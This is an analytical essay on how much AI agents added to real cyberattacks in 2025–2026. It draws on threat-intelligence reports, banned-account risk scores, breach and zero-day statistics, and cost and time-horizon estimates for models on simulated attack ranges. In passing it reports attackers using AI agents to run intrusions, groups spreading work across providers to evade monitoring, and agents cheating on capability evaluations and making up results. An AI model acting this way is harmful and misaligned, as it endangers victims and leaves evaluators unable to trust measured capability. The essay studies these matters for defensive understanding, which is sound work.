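In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to describe what AI added in each case. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for gains in speed, scale and depth, which is a useful way to sort the evidence.

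Speed is the easiest of the three to document because computer records include timestamps. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected access credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The report has no comparable times for people attacking the same systems without AI, so it can't show how much AI sped up these attacks.

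Victim counts can be more misleading. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Any intruder who got that far could have reached the same 200, so the count reflects the provider's access to customer data as much as the AI's contribution. The number of separate break-ins is a better measure of scale.

Depth is the most loosely defined category. It seems to cover both how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems and how difficult the work is, so it is the closest to expertise. The most striking example is the politically motivated hacker, a French speaker who worked alone in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. The hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. They used Claude to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, and it worked on at least four websites.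 They also built a search engine that combined stolen records with earlier leaks, so that anyone could look up people connected with the political movement the hacker opposed.

If the hacker was a beginner, this case is very strong evidence for Anthropic's claim. The report presents it as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, but gives no evidence of what this person could do before they had AI. Someone who knew enough to look for an unknown flaw, and to recognize when an attack on it worked, may already have been a good programmer. In that case, AI would have replaced a team's labor and filled gaps in one person's knowledge, which is impressive but doesn't show that AI can make a beginner this capable.

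The same uncertainty applies to the criminals. According to Anthropic, operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI. This is good evidence that they didn't need knowledge of each target, but weaker evidence about general skill, since even an expert has to learn an unfamiliar network.

One case shows that a persistent attacker can still fail to reach their goal. After earlier attacks on hotel-booking and financial companies, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adapting a single successful method to each. They wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

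The Russian-linked espionage group had more success. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and used a separate system to collect mail from at least eight other organizations. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. AI helped at every stage, but a person chose each target. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the report.

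Press coverage tended to blur these distinctions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opens with the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. But its most extensive case is the Russian-linked operation, in which a suspected state actor used AI to do more.

### An attack with no human in the loop

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group announced in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The main case was a system that found weaknesses in widely used software, then prepared and carried out attacks on them. Google believes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. If that is right, the system ran without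 the approvals that people still gave in the 2025 campaign.

People still had a role outside the intrusion. Somebody built the system and supplied its access to AI models, and a file in it contained instructions in Russian for whoever did so. Most of the known victims were French media, entertainment and education websites, and Google hasn't explained whether a person chose them. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, writes that at the level Google says attackers have reached, AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is consistent with "no human in the loop" if that phrase means that nobody had to approve or correct anything once the attack had begun.

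Investigators found victims' data on the system's server, so it clearly worked. But *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google didn't disclose how many organizations the system had breached. Without that number, or the number of attempts, nobody outside Google can tell whether it succeeded often or only occasionally. Otto also reports that such tools leave conspicuous traces because their makers give up stealth for speed, which would be a serious handicap in an operation that depends on staying hidden.

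It's also debatable whether this was the first such attack. A month earlier, Fagerland had described agents completing complex intrusions without human help, and in 2025 Anthropic had claimed the first attack carried out "largely" without human intervention. Each claim depends on how much setting up counts as human involvement, so the order of the announcements doesn't reliably show how quickly attacks are becoming autonomous.

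### The Binance theft

In the largest theft of the period, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews. The thieves also hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

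If Segal is right, a patient, state-backed group could still carry out an enormous theft mainly with human skills. To prepare, people had to win others' trust over a long period, which none of the agents in the other cases had to do. A case can prove that something is possible, but because people did this work, the theft doesn't show whether agents could have done it.

Investigators in this case also saw different evidence. An AI company can see what an attacker asks its model to do, but not the work people do elsewhere. A victim sees what happened on its own systems, but often can't tell whether the attacker wrote a message or program by hand or with AI. AI will therefore tend to look central in cases reported by AI companies and marginal in cases reported by victims, even if the operations were alike.

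### Which operations were sustained

Most of these cases easily last long enough or span enough targets to count as sustained, but far fewer show an attacker adapting to defenders.

| Operation | People | Known length | Targets | Recovery | Adaptation to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign | Unknown | Several days or more | About 30; a handful breached | Operators checked for false results | None reported |
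| Amazon's less skilled attacker | One or very few | 39 days | Over 600 devices | Poor | Moved to easier targets |
| Chinese-speaking hacker using Cairn | One | About three weeks | Over 1,200 sites; over 100 companies breached | Agents found other routes | None reported |
| Politically motivated hacker | One | About a month | 42; at least 14 breached | Fixed failing tools with AI | Prepared to return if a victim restored its systems |
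| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several, loosely linked | Hours to about three weeks | Many companies and their customers | Agents repeated tasks until they worked | Created new access to outlast password changes |
| Russian-linked espionage | Unknown | Not stated | Over 20 organizations | Agents rebuilt tools | Responded when security products detected its malware |
| Google's automated system | Unknown | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
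| Binance theft | State-backed group | Months | One company | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the Russian-linked operation clearly has all three marks of a sustained operation. Even there, the opponent Anthropic describes is mostly security software, and the report gives little detail about human defenders trying to remove the group. The operators also appear to work for a state service, so they are not newcomers.

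Among people working alone, the politically motivated hacker comes closest to running a sustained operation. This person attacked dozens of targets over about a month and planned for at least one likely response by a victim. But planning for a response is easier than dealing with one, and Anthropic doesn't describe defenders removing the hacker and the hacker then getting back in.

Amazon's attacker and the hacker using Cairn ran broad operations. They lost almost nothing by abandoning a difficult target, because there were always more, so they didn't need to adapt. ITPro reports a still faster case, in which a criminal used an AI coding assistant and a short prompt to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, and collected thousands of them. An operation like that can do a great deal of damage without ever facing a defender who has had time to react.

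The documented cases show that one person can now run a very broad operation with AI. None yet involves a person of demonstrably low skill who stayed inside a defended network for months.

### Who gets caught and who tells the story

Much of this evidence exists because operators were careless. Amazon's team found the attacker's plans, tools and victim data on a server that anyone could open. Fagerland found control panels that their owners had left exposed, some of which belonged to legitimate security testers. The automated system that Google reported was also on an exposed server. Anthropic's cases come from attackers who used its service while it was monitoring for misuse.

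Differences in detection affect which attackers appear in the record. Suppose that half of all attackers are careful, and that investigators find 20% of the careless ones but only 1% of the careful ones. Careful attackers would then make up about 5% of the known cases. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in detection rates has a similar effect. If skilled attackers tend to be more careful, the known cases will make AI-enabled attackers as a group look less skilled than they are.

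Reporters' choices can also skew the evidence in the opposite direction. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so the attackers it describes are probably more impressive than the average person it bans. Companies that publish these reports also have something to gain from them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) advertises Google's AI security product alongside its warning, and NorForge sells security for autonomous systems. When an AI company describes how much its model did for a spy, it also tells readers how capable the model is.

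Some details in these reports go against the reporter's interest. Anthropic gained little by revealing that Claude made up results, which makes that part of its account more believable. AWS likewise stressed how often its attacker failed, although it could have told a more frightening story. The best-supported case is probably the hacker using Cairn, because Reuters examined the records independently and several victims confirmed that an incident had occurred. However, victims have reasons to play down the damage, and criminals who want a ransom have reasons to exaggerate it.

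Long, quiet operations are the hardest to find, and investigators may discover them only after months or years. We have no documented case of a beginner keeping access to a network for six months, but that is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Documented cases also lag behind the technology. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used its strongest models, and the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range are only a few months old. If someone used one of those models to begin a year-long spying operation this autumn, the case would probably not become public before late 2027.

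## How common it is: data from banned accounts and incident counts

One hacker with AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies this autumn, but that case doesn't show how many other people were doing the same thing. To find out, researchers need data on many attackers or many attacks. Such data can show what share of attackers use AI for a given kind of work, and whether that share is rising.

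Calculating a share requires a denominator, the total from which the cases come. If an AI company bans 1,000 accounts for hacking, it matters whether 2,000 customers tried to misuse the product or 200,000 did. Measuring a trend requires stable detection, because investigators who get better at their work will find more attackers even if the number of attackers hasn't changed. Showing that AI caused the trend also requires a comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Each of the main public datasets lacks at least one of these.

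### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

The claim that orchestration now separates dangerous attackers from the rest comes from a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for the same reason in that period, but Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Their sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude for many tasks relative to people who made a single request.

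The researchers summarized each account's activity, picked out the attack techniques in it and matched them to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. An observation doesn't mean an attack worked or even took place. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analyzes most of the same data, explains that the observations cover both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had it carry out the technique as an agent.

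Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which Guru and colleagues calculated by adding three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the person's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and any other intelligence about them. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools. Vulnerability covers how far the model could enable the harm the person wanted and how risky the interface is, not the victim's weaknesses. Agentic coding tools and direct programming access get the most points for interface risk. Impact covers actual or potential consequences, based on automated misuse detectors and investigators' judgment.

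Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Suppose two accounts each score 60 when the three parts are added. The first belongs to someone who has built working malware but apparently never used it, and gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. The second gets 20 for each part. If we turn each part into a fraction of its maximum and multiply the fractions, the first account gets 0 and the second gets about 0.22.

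Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would still notice the unused malware. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who scores 60 may be no more likely to succeed than someone who scores 30.

### What the accounts were used for

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to help write malware, and 84% used it to avoid or disable defenses. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well.

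The 6.5% is this study's closest measure of how common AI-enabled sustained intrusions are, since an intruder who stays in a network for months usually has to move around it. By that measure, they were rare among Claude's known misusers up to March 2026. But some attackers may have used their own tools or another company's model to move around networks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the study, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Cybersecurity Dive describes a China-linked espionage group that used several companies' models, so each company could have seen only part of its work.

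### The rise in risk scores

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months studied to 56% in the next six. This increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points if each half-year contributed about 416 accounts.

However, nearly all of these accounts were rated medium. Anthropic gave Verizon an earlier version of the dataset, with 793 accounts from 11 of the 12 months, and less than 1% of them (at most seven accounts) were rated high or critical.

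The average score of 46.8 also suggests that the boundary between low and medium is near the middle of the distribution, where a small change in scores reclassifies many accounts. If we assume the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in every account's score would move the share above the boundary from 33% to 56%.

A few points could come from better products rather than different attackers. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same person could score higher by making the same request of a newer model or by switching from the chat window to Claude Code. The danger may really have increased in both cases, even though the attacker's skills had not changed.

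Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose there are always 1,000 low-risk misusers and 1,000 higher-risk ones:

| | Low-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Next six months | 200 | 250 | 56% |

Better detection alone could produce the same rise in the share that the study found, without any change in the attackers. But Anthropic would have had to go from catching 10% of the higher-risk accounts to 25%, while getting no better at catching the others. That is a large improvement for half a year, so better detection is probably not the whole explanation.

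Anthropic replies that the attackers' requests changed too. Searching for accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This fits a move from preparation to live operations, but investigators would also have seen this shift if they had become better at spotting live operations. The change was also modest, since the later stages of an attack remained a small part of the activity throughout the year and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

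The study also concludes that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. A rising share of higher-risk accounts in a selected sample can't establish that, because that share can rise while the total number of attackers falls. Even a rise in bans would be ambiguous unless we knew how many people used Claude in each period.

### From the accounts to orchestration

The study's main evidence that technical skill is only weakly related to risk is the correlation of 0.28 between an actor's skill and the rest of their risk score. Squaring that figure shows that skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues also found that leaving skill out of the score hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, but this is weaker evidence because the two versions of the score share most of their points and would produce similar rankings anyway.

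The correlation may understate how much skill matters. Claude had to judge people's skill from their prompts, and an expert who delegates only boring tasks can look like a beginner. Errors of this sort weaken a correlation. The selection of accounts may also weaken it, because Anthropic has little reason to ban someone who is both unskilled and harmless. The unskilled people in the sample were mostly banned because something else about them looked dangerous. Among everyone who tries to use AI for hacking, skill and danger could be much more closely related.

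Even if skill matters little, the data don't show that orchestration matters more. The researchers matched every observation to an existing catalogue entry, and the catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so their counts couldn't have revealed whether dangerous actors did more of it. The counts do show that the people with the highest scores "simply used Claude for more hands-on techniques" inside networks. Someone can do that by asking for help with one step at a time, without handing an operation over to agents.

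The link between hands-on work and high scores may also be partly circular. An investigator who sees someone moving through a victim's network is likely to rate the impact as high, which raises the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing whether skill predicted it, but they used the full score in their comparison for movement inside networks.

The orchestration argument depends heavily on one actor, the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the November 2025 campaign. The group received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to its use of agents to link the techniques.

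But the score doesn't measure orchestration, so orchestration could have raised it only indirectly. A total of 100 also requires full marks for threat, which includes technical skill. Anthropic therefore presumably rated this group as highly skilled, even though it is the best example of orchestration replacing skill. The group was also state-backed and broke into government targets, which would have earned it a high score even if people had done all the work themselves.

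Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in scores between actors who used agentic tools and those who used only the chat window, even though the scoring gives agentic tools extra points. If directing agents makes people dangerous, the first group might be expected to score higher. Guru and colleagues attribute the result to how common agents have become: 80% of the actors used Claude Code, so access to an agent no longer distinguishes anyone. This is reasonable, because many people use a coding agent just to write a single program. For the same reason, the choice of interface is a weak measure of how well someone directs an agent, and the study has no better measure that covers all 832 accounts.

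Anthropic accepts that the catalogue has this gap. It is discussing changes with MITRE and wants new categories for autonomous decisions and for linking the stages of an attack. It is also developing ways to detect these behaviors on its own service. Anthropic could compare orchestration with skill directly if graders who didn't know the risk scores graded the 832 accounts for orchestration.

### What Verizon found in breaches

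Verizon, which measures incidents from the victims' side, analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, its highest total for one year. The number of breaches worldwide may not have risen as much, because Verizon also added contributors and collected more data in bulk.

Verizon used Anthropic's data to examine how AI-assisted attackers try to get into networks. Phishing accounted for 44% of the relevant observations and exploiting software flaws for 32%. But in the breach data, phishing was the way in for 16% of cases, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organizations more successful, although it may be helping with fraud against individuals, which the report doesn't cover. A constant share is weak evidence of no effect, because if AI made every way of breaking in more successful, the number of breaches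 would rise but the shares could stay the same.

The exploitation of software flaws rose from 20% to 31% of breaches and is now the most common way in. AI may have contributed, but defenders also fell behind, which would have left attackers more unfixed flaws to exploit even if they had gained no new abilities. Organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to completely fix them rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

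Verizon also tested whether AI was helping people use rare techniques. For each observation in Anthropic's data, it counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue use the same technique. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

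This doesn't show whether AI supplies labor or expertise. A technique that every professional knows can still be too difficult for a beginner, and the data count requests from both as the same common technique. Verizon itself believes that AI is putting known techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers.

The breach data end in October 2025, early in the half-year when Anthropic's risk scores were higher, so they can't confirm the rise in those scores. Verizon's analysis of AI use relies on most of the same accounts, so it isn't independent confirmation either. The breach records also don't show whether attackers are new to the field. Verizon classifies outside attackers by type, such as state-affiliated or organized crime, and defines organized crime broadly as criminals who work in a systematic, repeatable way. A beginner who used agents to repeat the same attack on many companies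 would presumably fall in the same category as an established gang.

### Counts of exploited flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Finding one has traditionally taken considerable expertise, so a sustained rise in zero-days might be a sign that this expertise has become easier to obtain.

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the period up to August 2026. The average in that period was 11 a month, up from 8 a month in 2025, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 130.

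If zero-days came to light independently and at a constant rate, a change this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one group may exploit several flaws in the same campaign. But the recent counts may be too low. Tarre (2026) notes in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* that Google's counts can change when past incidents come to light, and incidents from 2025 have had more time to emerge.

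Attackers also exploited more flaws that were already public. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. If the zero-days are part of the same total, other flaws rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6 and account for a little over half of the growth. According to The Record, Google attributes the increase to the rapid exploitation of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" and says only that attackers may be using AI to do this.

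AI could also have increased these attacks without any attacker using it. The number of newly disclosed flaws doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and AI systems that search for bugs found some of them. Markovic describes one case in which an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Defenders were using the AI, and the attackers only had to read the announcement and act quickly.

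Neither count measures how many attackers there are. Six groups used the BeyondTrust flaw, but it counts as one exploited flaw, as it would if one group had used it against a thousand companies. The growth could come from newcomers or from established groups that now work faster.

Direct evidence of attackers using AI to develop zero-days is scarce. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed someone had developed with AI. It based this judgment on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity rating. A more careful criminal could have deleted both, so this method will miss some cases. Professional programmers also use AI now, so code that looks AI-written doesn't show that its author lacked skill.

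CyberScoop describes AI's contribution to exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 as muted, but adds that the major AI bug-hunting projects began only in April and May. The Next Web reports that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public, so that period may look different in a year.

Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, are known to have been exploited. Useful flaws may still be scarce, because most disclosed flaws are of little use to an attacker. Google rated 69% of those found without AI as low risk. So the surplus of flaws doesn't show that attackers have enough good ones, whereas the surplus of stolen bank passwords did suggest that thieves weren't short of passwords.

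### When nearly every attacker uses AI

Attackers who don't use AI are becoming harder to find as a comparison group. Cybersecurity Dive reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it is now safe to assume that every attacker uses AI for something. If this is even nearly true, the share of attacks that involve AI will soon stop being useful, because it will stay close to 100% whether AI makes attackers much more effective or only helps with minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

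When half of all criminal groups used AI, researchers could try to compare those groups with the other half, allowing for differences in skill and money. If 990 groups out of 1,000 use AI, the remaining ten are probably unusual. They may be so skilled that they don't need it, so cautious that they won't leave records with an AI company, or barely active. Researchers could learn little from these ten about how the other 990 would do without AI.

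Researchers could instead compare attackers who use AI in different ways, or study what happens when attackers' access suddenly changes. If a group's attacks slow down after an AI company closes its accounts, the group was probably getting something from AI that it couldn't easily replace. Studying this requires information from both the AI company, which knows when it closed the accounts, and the victims, who know when the attacks slowed.

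Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. With enough matches, researchers could estimate how many misusers go on to attack someone and how many of those attacks succeed. They could also check whether a high risk score predicts real harm, and track whether individual actors need fewer attempts per success over time.

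The existing datasets are difficult to join. Anthropic anonymized its accounts so that readers can't identify the actors, and Verizon's records are so thoroughly anonymized that its own team can't match them to well-known breaches. Someone would have to match the records before the identifying details were removed, perhaps an organization that both sides trust. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers would still be missing from the AI companies' records. In the combined data, someone who had switched to such a model would look the same as someone who had stopped using AI.

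## Labor replaced: estimates of hours, staff and cost

Labor substitution means that AI does work people would otherwise have had to do. Researchers estimate it in hours of skilled human time, people an actor no longer needs, or money saved. These estimates add to records of who used AI and whom they attacked, which wouldn't show how much of the work AI did even if they were complete.

Estimates of the hours, staff and money that AI saves can differ widely for the same operation. Suppose a criminal group has three members who each work 40 hours a week. One writes tools, one breaks into networks and one sorts the stolen data. AI takes over 90% of each job, so human work falls from 120 hours a week to 12. If any one member can do what is left of all three jobs, the group can drop the other two. If the rest of each job still needs its own specialist, the group can't drop anyone, and if the members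 split the takings equally, it saves no money either. It still gains 108 hours a week for other attacks.

Counting hours can also overstate how much labor AI replaces, because AI makes it worthwhile to do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. An attacker who used to try 20 websites a month may have agents try 1,000. The extra 980 attempts would have taken people a very long time, but the agents making them didn't replace anyone, because the attacker would never have hired people for that work.

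### How a time horizon works

A time horizon describes a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR developed the usual method for software tasks. Evaluators estimate or measure how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. A common form of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

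Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

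*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) relates the horizon to how often a model makes mistakes. If a task consists of independent steps, and the model fails at each with a small probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with overall probability q is approximately:

n ≈ ln(1 ÷ q) ÷ ε

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Requiring higher reliability shortens it sharply. By this formula, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Agents that repair their own mistakes will have longer horizons than the formula predicts.

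### The cyber estimates

AISI calculates its cyber horizons from self-contained security tasks, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months (about 2.8-fold growth a year). In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (5.9-fold a year). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Extrapolating the faster trend from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gives a horizon of about 45 minutes for a model released in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

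These results were too good for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and if a model hardly ever fails, AISI can't tell at what task length its success rate starts to fall. When AISI removed the token limit, it couldn't calculate a horizon at all. By late November 2026, AISI's blog had no newer estimate, including for the GPT-6 models that solved Zero Energy. The existing figures show only that the best models of spring 2026 could handle self-contained security tasks that take an expert about a working day.

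The doubling time is somewhat more reliable than the horizon itself. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar pace on METR's software tasks, with the 50% horizon doubling every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. But all these trends depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, and AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks.

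Two other estimates show how quickly measured time horizons in cybersecurity have risen. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* put the 50% horizon of the best models at six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Its author estimated how long the tasks would take humans, without timing anyone. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* later gave GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of just over three hours.

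In that later work, GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of the gain may be luck, since it retried only failed tasks, but AISI also notes that horizon estimates depend on the token budget.

Cheating can make an agent's time horizon look too long. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut to the hidden string in an eight-hour task hasn't done eight hours of work, so evaluators have to catch the shortcut before they count the task as a success.

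Time horizons also treat a lack of expertise as a lack of time. Sperisen and colleagues tested agents on the challenges from RAND's trial, and the agents solved each one in under an hour. An expert could say how many hours of work an agent saved, but a novice who would never have finished without it gained an ability, which can't be measured in hours.

### Fourteen hours or twenty

Estimating the labor replaced requires a figure for how long people would take to do the same work. AISI has two such figures for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Rob Bowley's April 2026 blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI estimate of 14 hours. AISI gave roughly 20 hours in its later comparison of open and closed models.

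For a model that completes the range, the longer estimate implies 43% more labor replaced. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals about 2.4 months of AI progress. It is small compared with the jump between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but large enough to change the result of a cost comparison.

Counting steps instead of hours can overstate how much labor the AI replaces, because the later steps take longer. By Bowley's account, the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) but only about six of the 14 human hours of work (43%).

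### What a successful attack costs

A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85, or about £65, with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An expert who charges $125 an hour would cost $1,750 for 14 hours, about 20 times as much. But neither Opus model ever completed the attack, so an attacker who needed the data at the end would have paid $85 for nothing. A fair comparison has to include the failures:

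cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Bowley made this adjustment for Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in three of ten runs. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for it as for Opus 4.6, and Bowley assumed that it would also use more tokens on the harder final steps. That gave about $880 per run and $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert would need 14 hours, which would cost $1,750 to $2,625 at British rates of $125 to $190 an hour. Bowley concluded that an experienced person was cheaper, more reliable and at least as quick.

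Bowley was right to count the failures, but $880 is probably too high. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and the Opus run that Bowley started from reached that limit at a cost of about $80. At five times the price, a full-length Mythos run would cost about $400, unless the model wrote a larger share of the tokens, since companies charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The cost per success would then be about $1,300, which is less than the lowest estimate for human labor.

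| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | | | |
| Mythos Preview, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900 |
| Mythos Preview, at the token limit | About $400 | 3 of 10 | $1,300 |
| Later version, at the same price | About $400 | 6 of 10 | $670 |
| Expert, 14 hours at $125–190 | $1,750–2,660 | Assumed 100% | $1,750–2,660 |
| Expert, 20 hours at $125–190 | $2,500–3,800 | Assumed 100% | $2,500–3,800 |
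| **Zero Energy** | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | About $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | About $168 |

The April figures were too uncertain to settle the matter. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and so with a cost per success of roughly $600 to $6,000. The human estimate also excludes failures, because AISI estimated how long an expert would take to complete the attack but not how many experts would succeed.

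The comparison also leaves out the value of unfinished work. Bowley's figures imply that the best Opus run did about six hours of expert work for $80, or roughly $13 an hour. If a person could have taken over from there, AI would have saved money even before any model could complete the range.

The newer results mostly overturn Bowley's conclusion. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which has better protection than The Last Ones, at a median cost of $168. That would buy about 80 minutes of an expert's time at $125 an hour. Thesis9 points out that AISI didn't compare the models with human attackers, but an expert seems very unlikely to break into Zero Energy in 80 minutes. AI now looks reliable and cheaper than an expert on simulations with little or no defense.

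It is less clear whether AI is faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, about as long as an expert might need for the easier range. But an agent can work through the night, so it would finish within a day, while a person would need two or three days.

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one median GPT-6.2 Astra run, an attacker could make about 140 attempts with DeepSeek's model. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one would probably succeed. But more attempts won't help if the model always fails at the same step, so a cheaper model doesn't necessarily make a successful attack cheaper.

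Some attackers pay nothing for AI. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's September report used stolen access keys, so someone else was charged. For attackers who do pay, the cost may be trivial, as it was for the hacker whose AI cost about $50 per breached company. At these prices, model costs hardly limit anyone, and most of the remaining expense is people.

### Why hours replaced are not staff replaced

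People still have to supervise agents, and supervision can cost more than the agents do. Lin and colleagues report that one version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run on the university network, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester. If an attacker paid one tester $60 an hour to watch one such system, the total would be $78 an hour, more than the tester alone. If the tester could watch ten systems, the cost per system would fall to $24 an hour.

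The version that came second in the test used several companies' models and cost about $59 an hour, more than three times as much as the $18 version. Compared with a wage of $60 an hour, that leaves almost no room for the cost of supervision. The choice of wage matters just as much. The $60 figure comes from an average salary, but the professionals in the study earned about $200 an hour, and the salary in Google DeepMind's cost estimates works out at about $240 an hour.

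The supervisor also needs different skills. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* lists understanding what AI can and can't do, recognizing when a person has to intervene, and keeping track of the overall strategy without getting lost in details. An actor who replaces five technicians with agents may therefore need a supervisor who is harder to find than any of them.

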